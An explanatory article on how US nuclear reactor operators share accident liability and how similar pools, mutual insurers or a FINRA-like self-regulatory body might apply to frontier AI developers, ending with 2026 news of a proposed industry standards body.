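# Shared liability pools and mutual self-regulation among frontier AI developers

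## How reactor operators insure one another, and what an AI version would mean

In a liability pool, several firms together pay for damage that one of them causes to outsiders. US nuclear power reactor operators have belonged to one since 1975. If an accident at one plant does more harm to the public than that plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors must help pay. Since 1979 the operators have inspected and rated one another's plants through a common body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

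Some writers on AI policy have suggested similar arrangements for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters hope that companies will monitor how their rivals work if they might have to pay for a rival's disaster. Sceptics expect companies to leave the monitoring to others, use the pool as cover for collusion, or run out of money before victims receive any. As of December 2026, no such pool exists for AI, and the usual model for one is the reactor owners' pool.

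### What happens after an accident

The pool's legal basis is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. The Act covers harm to the public from a nuclear accident: injury, illness, property damage, and the living costs of people who have to evacuate. The July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, gives the sums in force at that date.

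Plant owners buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site, regardless of how many reactors it has. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a group of US insurance companies that share the risk. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025. The law sets the amount of cover at the most that private insurers will sell. It last rose on 1 January 2024, from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society.

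Once claims from an accident pass $500 million, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This payment is called a retrospective premium because pool members owe it only after an accident. Large reactors have a capacity of at least 100 megawatts, which includes every commercial reactor now running in the United States. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool, 94 in operation and one, Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, that no longer runs. Together, their owners could contribute about $15 billion. American Nuclear Insurers administers this layer, but all the money would come from the nuclear industry.

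The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly ceiling on payments at $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion for the whole pool, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The ceiling spares owners a sudden large bill, but victims may wait longer for their money.

If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each owner can owe up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total for one accident, including private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. The President must then send Congress an estimate of the damage and a plan for compensating the victims, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The Act does not name a source for the extra funds.

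Suppose an accident does $8 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $7.5 billion, paying about $79 million per reactor over four years. A company with ten reactors would owe about $790 million for an accident at a plant it had never run. If the damage were $40 billion instead, every owner would pay the maximum, and nearly $24 billion would be left uncovered for Congress to deal with.

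Liability depends very little on fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must waive most legal defences, so claimants need to show only their injury or damage, what it cost them, and that the release caused it. They can bring the whole claim against the plant's owner even if the company that designed a valve or serviced a pump was to blame. Pool members also owe the same amount per reactor however well they run their plants. The reactor owner Constellation Energy describes the arrangement, in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its accounts, as "mandatory participation in a financial protection pool" that covers an incident at any US reactor.

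### From a government promise to an industry one

The 1957 Act contained no pool of this kind. Insurers would sell only $60 million of cover, and utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability. Congress therefore promised up to $500 million of federal money on top of the $60 million, and capped liability for any one accident at the total, $560 million. It wanted to ensure that money would be available to compensate victims and to remove a deterrent to private investment.

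Congress shifted liability toward the industry in 1975 by adding the retrospective premium, set at $5 million per reactor. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that the consultancy ICF drafted for the NRC, explains that the overall cap stayed at $560 million, so each newly licensed reactor added $5 million to the industry's share and took $5 million off the government's. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the premiums totaled $400 million and private insurance supplied the other $160 million, which in effect reduced the federal promise to large reactors to zero. From then on, the cap rose with the size of the pool.

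In 1988 Congress made the pool far bigger by raising the maximum to $63 million per reactor and adding the 5 percent surcharge. It also required regular adjustments for inflation.

| Year | Maximum retrospective premium per reactor | In 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $5 million | $24 million |
| 1988 | $63 million | $136 million |
| 1993 | $75.5 million | $134 million |
| 1998 | $83.9 million | $132 million |
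| 2005 | $95.8 million | $125 million |
| 2008 | $111.9 million | $133 million |
| 2013 | $121.3 million | $133 million |
| 2018 | $131.1 million | $131 million |
| 2023 | about $158 million | |

The right-hand column shows that the last increase in real terms was in 1988. Later increases have roughly kept pace with inflation. The total also depends on the number of reactors that share the bill, which fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still counts 94 licensed reactors, at 54 sites, as of August 2026. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, which would enlarge the pool if they rejoin it.

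Congress most recently extended the Act in 2024, by 40 years, so the NRC can bring newly licensed reactors under the scheme until the end of 2065. The draft by Arceneaux and colleagues had recommended a ten-year extension.

No owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The Congressional Research Service found in February 2025 that no accident since 1957 had caused more public damage than private insurance could cover. The closest the industry came was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers then had $140 million of cover in place and paid out about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. From 1957 to the end of 2018, claimants and plants reported 243 alleged incidents to American Nuclear Insurers, which cost about $522 million in total.

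Because no reactor owner has yet owed a payment to the pool, the record offers no evidence on whether the owners of the 95 reactors would pay promptly, or at all, in the year after a catastrophe. Any effect the pool has had on how they run their plants, or on how closely they watch each other, came from the possibility of owing that payment.

### Harm to outsiders and a firm's own losses

Three Mile Island cost its owners far more than it cost the insurers who paid the public's claims. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and $973 million, nearly fourteen times the $71 million those insurers paid. Price-Anderson covered none of the cleanup, because the Act excludes damage to the plant where the accident happens. Liability, or third-party, insurance pays outsiders whom the policyholder has harmed. The policyholder's own losses, such as damage to its plant, fall under property,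 or first-party, insurance.

After the accident, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to afford a cleanup, so it began requiring at least $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance at every site. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides it. NEIL is a mutual insurer, meaning its policyholders own it and share its losses and surpluses. According to SWK's forum post *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, any profit stays in the company or goes back to the members as dividends or lower premiums.

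Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also separates harm to third parties from the losses of those who build or deploy AI systems. The distinction probably matters more for AI than for reactors. A meltdown wrecks a plant worth billions to its owner, who would have strong reasons to take care even if someone else paid every outside claim. A developer whose model helped a criminal shut down a hospital network might lose customers and face new rules, but it would still have its data centres and the model. Most of the losses would fall on other people, and whether the developer paid for them would depend on liability law and its finances.

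### Two ways in which liability loses its grip

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and so is not fully deterred by them. If a company worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it loses $20 billion and the victims bear the rest. Its shareholders therefore have no financial reason to treat a $100 billion accident as worse than a $20 billion one when deciding how much to spend on safety. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that frontier developers are to some extent judgment-proof, and that liability for catastrophes will not by itself make them cautious enough. Using reactors as the precedent, Trout proposes compulsory insurance up to a fixed cap. This turns a remote and uncertain loss into an annual premium.

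Liability pools, like other insurance, create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the cost. If N equal firms each have a small probability p of causing a loss L in a given year, and they split every loss evenly, each expects to pay pL/N for its own accidents and (N − 1)pL/N for the others'. The total, pL, is what a firm would expect to pay alone if it could always pay in full, but only 1/N of it now depends on the firm's own care. That share is about 1 percent for the owner of a single reactor in a pool of 95, and it would be 20 percent for one of five equal AI developers.

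The rest of each member's bill depends on what the other members do, which is why there is hope that members will watch one another. But sharing the bill could also make each member less careful, because the others are helping to pay.

Critics of Price-Anderson have long called its liability cap a subsidy, since it shields the industry from the cost of the worst accidents. Plant owners have to estimate accident costs when they renew their licences. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the owners' estimates of off-site economic costs in the most extreme accident modelled ranged from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion. The upper figure is more than three times what the insurance and the pool could raise today. Trout answers that liability is always limited to what the responsible firm can pay before it goes bankrupt. A legal cap set well above that point, with compulsory insurance up to the cap,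 leaves the firm answerable for more than it would be under unlimited liability. This argument holds only if the cap is that high and the money to pay up to it is available.

### Three arrangements that go by the name of the nuclear model

People who propose copying the reactor operators may mean any of three things, all of which the nuclear industry has.

Members of the Price-Anderson pool pay assessments after a disaster. The pool costs almost nothing in ordinary years, holds no reserves, and needs little staff. It also gives nobody a routine reason to inspect a member's plant. No underwriter has to decide whether to accept a reactor or what to charge for it, because the law fixes both membership and the maximum assessment. Whether the pool can collect the money depends on the members' finances when the assessments are due.

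Members of a mutual insurer funded in advance pay premiums every year to build up reserves, and its managers decide whom to cover and on what terms. A bad risk costs the other members money, so they have a reason to inspect applicants and to charge careless ones more or turn them away. Such a mutual could insure against harm to outsiders, but NEIL's on-site cover protects the reactor owners' own property, so it isn't proof that rivals will jointly insure the public against one another's disasters. A mutual can also combine advance funding with later charges by reserving the right to ask its members for more after a bad year.

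The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants and spreads good practice but pays no claims. A body like this that writes and enforces rules for its members is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and many SROs work under a government agency. Members follow an SRO's rules because they fear embarrassment, the regulator, or losing a benefit of membership. For reactor owners, one such benefit is insurance, since Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) accepts only INPO members, as Trout points out. This makes it hard to tell how much of INPO's influence comes from peer pressure and how much from members' need to keep their insurance.

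An AI version of any of these would need terms that the nuclear industry could more or less take for granted. A pool needs a trigger. For reactors, the NRC decides whether a release of radiation was serious enough for the waiver of defences to apply, and the dollar value of the claims determines who pays. Trout proposes special liability rules for a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Possible tests include the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and damage to critical infrastructure. Somebody would have to apply those tests to a system that other people had modified and put to their own uses. A pool also needs a unit for dividing the bill. This is easy for reactors because large ones count about equally. AI developers could use revenue, computing power or models released,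 and the choice would affect how much each firm pays.

An AI pool would have only a handful of members, all competing directly with one another, whereas the nuclear pool has 95 reactors. With so few members, each would carry a larger share of any loss and could more easily learn what the others were doing. Each would also have more to gain from a competitor's secrets.

It is unclear whether shared liability would lead AI developers to watch one another as closely as a self-regulatory body promises to, whether they paid assessments after a disaster or funded a mutual in advance. INPO inspects reactors regardless of who owes money, but liability does not by itself lead to inspections. A developer that might have to pay for a rival's disaster could press the rival to be careful, but it could also lobby for a lower cap or assume that other members would do the checking. A mutual's managers would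 have more reason to inspect, provided the companies they inspected, which would also own the mutual, allowed them to act on what they found.

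## The case for making developers pay for one another's disasters

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, all the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman expects this rule to leave more money for victims and to give each company a reason to care how its rivals work.

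His model is the state insurance guaranty association rather than the reactor pool. US states require insurers to join these associations. When a member becomes insolvent, the association pays that member's policyholders, usually up to a limit. It collects the money from the insurers still in business, so they help cover the obligations of competitors they may have thought reckless.

Friedman thinks current incentives lead developers to do too little about safety. He doubts that any one developer could pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, or of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Competition makes this worse, because a company that moves computing power and staff from building its next model to testing its current one may lose ground to rivals that don't. Each company therefore cuts corners, even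 if all would prefer to slow down. Regulators are too slow to correct the problem. If they required audits only of models above a certain number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), smaller models might become just as dangerous before anyone updated the rule.

### How the bill would be divided

Each firm would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI products. He compares this to the formulas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to set what each US bank pays toward insuring deposits. He does not specify the weights, so the formula and firms in this example are invented.

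Suppose there are four frontier developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson. An attacker uses Birch's model to black out several states, and the courts hold Birch liable for $100 billion. Birch pays $20 billion, which is all it has, and the other three owe the remaining $80 billion. Each firm's portion of that is the average of its share of the three firms' combined computing power and its share of their combined AI revenue.

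| Firm | Share of computing power | Share of AI revenue | Average | Owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 60% | 55% | $44 billion |
| Cedar | 30% | 30% | 30% | $24 billion |
| Damson | 20% | 10% | 15% | $12 billion |

If Alder had used 40 percent less computing power, its share would have dropped to 37.5 percent and its bill to $39 billion. The total would still be $80 billion, so Cedar would owe $27 billion and Damson $14 billion, although neither had changed anything. If Alder had instead kept its computing power and doubled its safety staff, it would still owe $44 billion. Friedman wants the formula to encourage firms to lower their risk, but these inputs mostly measure size. To charge careful firms less, someone would have to judge how careful each one is.

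Friedman's article also sets no limit on what a developer can owe, whereas the law caps what reactor owners can owe. Alder's liability therefore depends on how large a disaster Birch causes, and victims may not be fully compensated if Alder can't pay.

Friedman lets the companies decide how to reduce their shared risk, because they know more than regulators and can act faster. He expects them to share tools for detecting and constraining dangerous behaviour in AI models. Such tools are hard to profit from, since rivals can copy them once they are public, but a company that might have to pay for a rival's failure would gain by giving them away. Firms might also agree on safety practices and outside audits, and Friedman proposes that lawmakers add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

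Developers might set up a mutual insurer to cover their new exposure. Many of the largest US law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients. Friedman imagines an AI mutual that sells basic cover to firms that meet minimum safety standards and further cover to those that do more. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account of the proposal, Friedman presents the mutual as one option among several and says the companies may find something more efficient.

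All of this depends on a court first holding some developer liable. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely do so, the other firms will have little reason to fear having to pay. This is a serious condition because the immediate cause of a disaster may be a criminal who misused a model. If insurers began to sell catastrophe cover to developers, the insurers would pay first, and rivals would pay only after larger losses.

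### Why a firm would still take care

Friedman's main answer to the problem of moral hazard is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay only after the responsible firm has used up its ability to pay. Guaranty associations likewise pay nothing until a member is insolvent. In the example, Birch loses its whole $20 billion before Alder owes anything. Birch would lose the same $20 billion without the pool, so the pool gives it no new reason to be careless. Its only new reason to be careful is whatever pressure the other firms apply.

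Friedman would relax the threshold in some cases. Birch might be close to a major safety advance, or be the company best placed to prevent further harm. Its collapse could also hand its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner or a foreign competitor. He therefore considers starting the rivals' payments at a fixed sum or at a percentage of the responsible firm's capacity, or letting a public authority decide. Exhaustion of that capacity could remain the default, with exceptions.

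If the rivals began to pay once damages passed $10 billion, Birch would save $10 billion, and the other three would owe $90 billion instead of $80 billion. Friedman would limit this windfall by making the rivals' payments conditional loans, which Birch would have to repay to the common fund over time. The government could also cut off Birch's grants and deny it regulatory safe harbours, which protect firms from penalties if they follow set practices.

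An exception for firms that are too useful to lose creates a problem that repayment doesn't fully remove. The largest developers are the most likely to qualify, and a company that expects officials to rescue it has less to fear from a catastrophe. The simple threshold is harsher, but a firm cannot lobby its way around it as easily.

Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists, since judgment-proof firms take risks at the public's expense. Shared residual liability would shift that cost to their competitors. He thinks this could make the hazard useful, because competitors would have more reason to press a firm to stop if they suspected it had grown reckless knowing that others would share the bill.

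Competitors are better placed than the public to recognise a dangerous model, since they build similar ones. But under Friedman's rule, Alder gains no right to see Birch's test results, delay a release, or charge Birch more for taking risks. It would have to bargain for those powers, and Birch would have most reason to refuse if it were ahead in the race.

### An insurer that the developers own

An insurer can demand such powers as a condition of cover. Cristian Trout, who earlier used the reactor precedent to argue for compulsory insurance, now wants frontier developers to form a mutual. He and his co-authors, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that prices and insures AI risk. Their employer could benefit from a law requiring developers to buy insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout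 (2026) says he completed the underlying research before he joined the company, which did not fund it.

Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard when firms already have too little reason to take care and their insurer has strong reasons to make them more careful. He finds that frontier AI developers meet the first condition. Besides the race and the judgment-proof problem, he points to safety research, which costs one company money but also benefits its competitors. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each company would rather let others pay to prevent it.

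Trout thinks a poorly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If the law covered many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million, insurers would sell policies and wait to see what losses occurred. They would exclude the worst risks if the law let them. The richest developers would use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little independence from it.

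He would instead require insurance from only a few developers, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, four times the cover a reactor site carries. The law would bar pure captives and accept only insurers with a strong credit rating.

No ordinary insurer is likely to sell that much. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, but that the market would probably fail well before $2 billion. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government would make insurance companies offer the cover together,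 at higher premiums than in a mutual.

The mutual would base each developer's premium on its risk and the scale of its activities, and could refuse to cover firms that failed to adopt certain safeguards. Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as reactor operators have done in their own programmes, because most of the relevant expertise sits inside the AI companies. No single member would control its board. As the only insurer in its market, the mutual would keep more of the benefit of any safety research it funded. If insurers competed, one could fund research that made its customers safer and then lose those customers to another insurer.

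Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, add that members would review one another's incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for this work. Most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, without anyone with technical knowledge establishing what went wrong.

### Whether a mutual would make developers safer

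In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist use the Philadelphia Contributionship as their model. Benjamin Franklin founded this mutual in 1752 to insure houses against fire, and it encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. But its members were protecting their own homes. A developers' mutual would mostly insure against harm to strangers, so its members would feel a loss through higher premiums, and perhaps through damage to the industry's reputation.

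Trout also reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. These cases are limited evidence for mutuals because they leave out the ones that changed nothing. The studies he cites on pollution insurance are more useful, since they compare types of risk. Insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, whereas insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made firms less careful or improved their behaviour only slightly. That pattern supports his choice to restrict the requirement to catastrophes.

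Other researchers, including Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers can price AI risk well enough to reward safer companies. Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult, because the technology changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide, but argues that insurers can still make cover conditional on particular safeguards, much as cyber insurers now require multi-factor login. Even crude premiums based on the size and use of a company's products would discourage it from deploying them too widely, although they wouldn't reward it for taking more care. A liability formula based on computing power and revenue has the same weakness.

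He also argues that insurers can price a catastrophe reasonably well with little data, provided they know they are covering it. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. But reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models, so an estimate for AI may be out of date before anyone can check it.

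Where victims must prove negligence, courts usually compare the defendant's conduct with industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could limit its losses by keeping the industry's safety standard low. Trout warns that such an insurer might bring careless members up to the standard without trying to raise it, and might even discourage the safest members from exceeding it. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove fault, much as after a severe reactor accident. Without such a change, a developer-owned mutual might serve developers better than it serves the public.

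### Money from outside the industry

Two billion dollars per developer is small compared with the disasters Friedman describes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes layers of cover, with the mutual near the bottom and other sources of money above it. Its co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper predicts that private markets could cope, under strain, with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and argues that most of the money beyond that must come from governments.

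Catastrophe bonds would add some capital from investors, who receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The issuer then uses that money to pay claims. It is already in a trust, so nobody has to collect it after the disaster. These bonds are expensive, however, and supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market. They also need a clear test for when investors lose their money. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a comparison of possible insurance structures, finds no suitable measure for AI, and a badly chosen one could leave a real loss unpaid. The paper also rates a federal backstop highest for capacity to cover extreme losses but lowest for near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one.

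An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay the government for that protection through fees that reflect their risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in surveys. To encourage honesty, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

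Trout and colleagues also support residual liability like Friedman's, for harm that would otherwise bankrupt the firm responsible. They argue that developers already share an informal liability, since one company's disaster would turn the public against all of them. The proposals are therefore compatible, but Friedman would impose the liability and let companies decide whether to form a mutual, while Trout and colleagues would require insurance and use that requirement to create the mutual.

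### Who pays, when, and who inspects

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would instead use an industry-run pool for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. He also proposes compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers and federal reinsurance for extreme events. He cites nuclear power as one precedent, though the reactor pool pays only when an accident is too large for private insurance. A pool for recurring losses would give its managers regular claims to learn from, but it would leave rival developers with little money at stake in the worst disasters.

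| Design | Who pays when a developer causes harm | When the others pay | Who has reason to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals in proportion to risk | After a catastrophe | Rivals, but only with the powers they can negotiate |
| Compulsory mutual | The mutual up to its limit, with investors and government above | Through regular premiums | The mutual's staff, as a condition of cover |
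| Three-tier scheme | Private insurers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones | As ordinary losses arise | Private insurers and the pool's managers |

Birch's $100 billion blackout would cost its rivals $80 billion under Friedman's rule. A mutual with a $2 billion limit would lose $2 billion. In Stetler's scheme, federal reinsurance would cover most of the loss beyond Birch's private insurance and its own money. The mutual would still have the clearest right to examine Birch before the blackout, because Birch would need its cover to operate legally. If rivals also owed what remained after the mutual and Birch had paid, poor inspections could cost them tens of billions of dollars. They would therefore have a strong reason to give the mutual's inspectors real authority, even though the same inspectors would also examine them.

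## The case for self-regulation without shared liability

AI developers that shared the cost of a disaster would still need someone with the authority to inspect them beforehand. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that Congress should create that authority directly, without cost-sharing. Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, wants frontier developers to belong to a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that writes binding safety rules under a federal agency. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers.

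Like Friedman, Thomas thinks competition is the main obstacle to safety, and he adds that a company that falls behind may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and to OpenAI, which shortened its testing before release. He also agrees that regulators know less than the companies and move more slowly.

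He prefers rules to liability mainly because some of the harms AI companies warn about may be irreversible. No payment can make up for such harms, so somebody has to check a model before its public release. Supporters of pooling would answer that the prospect of paying changes how firms behave beforehand, but that depends on firms taking a remote chance of paying seriously.

### How stockbrokers regulate one another

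The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, has worked through self-regulatory organizations (SROs) since 1934. A company that sells shares to the public can choose its stock exchange, and with it a set of rules, but a brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

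FINRA writes the rules on matters from record-keeping to fraud, and the SEC can reject them. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them while the public comments. Major revisions go out for comment first and usually take a few months.

FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it, or bar it from the business permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC requires that most of FINRA's directors come from outside the industry.

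### What an AI version would do

Thomas wants Congress to set up a new supervising agency and to require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The thresholds might combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Forum in 2023 to coordinate their safety work, and when Thomas wrote, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. The Forum has no legal powers, compulsory membership or government supervisor.

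Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Developers would lend safety staff to the committees that wrote the audit rules, and member fees would let the SRO pay market wages, which a government agency cannot do.

In Thomas's example, a developer's new model scores above a set level on the Forum's test for help with biological weapons. The developer must then run a further list of tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court itself, as the SEC can.

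Compulsory membership distinguishes this proposal from the promises developers already make. If every developer must run the same tests, none falls behind a rival by running them. The statute would also let the companies agree on standards without breaking competition law, as the law already does for brokers. The argument covers only developers that US law can reach, and Thomas does not say what the SRO would do about a foreign developer that ignored it.

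### His objection to shared liability

Thomas accepts that shared residual liability might slow the AI race, while ordinary lawsuits would not. But he thinks shared liability would recreate a self-regulatory organization through one-on-one bargaining between companies, with no transparency, democratic accountability or public participation. He adds that it would not address moral hazard without a complicated insurance system.

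The complaint about bargaining has some force, because whatever Alder and Birch agreed under Friedman's rule would be a private contract. Outsiders would not learn what level of risk the companies had accepted, and a small developer with little to offer might get poor terms. FINRA, by contrast, has to publish a proposed rule, and anyone can object to it. A mutual insurer would replace the separate bargains with common terms, but those terms would also be private unless a law required their disclosure.

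The complaint about moral hazard is weaker. Friedman's answer to it, the exhaustion threshold, needs no insurance at all.

Thomas also doubts that the nuclear industry shows insurance working as regulation. The NRC watches reactors closely, and the operators founded INPO only after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island. He notes that a reactor site carries $500 million of private cover, less than the $750 million to $2 billion that airlines buy for a single aircraft. He writes that the government provides the next tier, but it is the reactor owners' own pool. His case against the nuclear precedent leaves out this pool, the part that supporters of pooling most want to copy.

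His other comparison is cyber insurance. Insurers struggled for decades to make their customers more secure, and succeeded in recent years mostly by insisting on old precautions such as prompt software updates. Thomas concludes that insurers can eliminate the worst practices but are badly placed to discover the best ones for a new kind of model. That seems right for ordinary insurers, but less clearly right for a mutual whose inspectors come from the developers, because they would have much the same expertise as his SRO.

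### What a lenient member has to lose

Supporters of pooling can reply that the members of Thomas's SRO would have little financial stake in one another's conduct. Their fees would not rise if one of them caused a catastrophe. After Birch's blackout, Alder, Cedar and Damson would owe nothing toward the $80 billion that Birch could not pay, and Alder might pick up Birch's customers. Alder therefore has a commercial reason to want the rules enforced against Birch. But all four companies would sit on the board that wrote the rules, and Alder has much less reason to want strict ones, because they would delay its own models too.

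In finance, for example, economists reported in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the customers' expense. The dealers' own SRO, from which FINRA later grew, had not stopped it. Thomas mentions the scandal as a lesson already learned, since the SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on governing boards. But members gained from lax supervision while outsiders paid for it, and an AI disaster would divide gains and losses in much the same way.

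It also matters who pays the supervisor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, but critics worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would have industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would not let any AI company's money influence the definition of a safe or tested model.

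Thomas would rely on the independent directors, public comment and an agency willing to overrule the board. He also argues that a dozen developers are far easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide. He concedes, though, that a dozen very powerful members need stronger checks. If those checks worked, the members' potential losses would matter less. But the members would still lobby the agency and lend staff to the committees, and a company facing a $44 billion bill for Birch's mistakes would probably lobby for different things than a company facing no bill.

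Members of an SRO would still share the informal liability that Trout and colleagues describe, but the threat of a public backlash is hard to weigh against a particular release date. Another proposal Thomas discusses, which its supporters call private governance, would make the threat more definite. The government would certify several private governing bodies, and companies that joined one would gain protection from lawsuits. If one member's failure led the government to withdraw a body's certificate, all its members would lose that protection. Members would therefore have a stake in one another's conduct without a common fund, but the protection would limit what victims could claim. Thomas objects that the plan would also allow bodies with very few members, where peer pressure would be slight.

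Nothing in his design would prevent Congress from adding shared liability to it. He doesn't consider the combination.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

Within three months of Thomas's article, the Trump administration was considering something similar. In June 2026 it had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies called these interventions excessive. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and independent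 technical experts would sit on the board.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but the President had not yet seen it. It remained unclear how the regulator would raise its money and which tests it would run.

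The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed it publicly. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been talking. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Nine days after OpenAI's confirmation, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch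 by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

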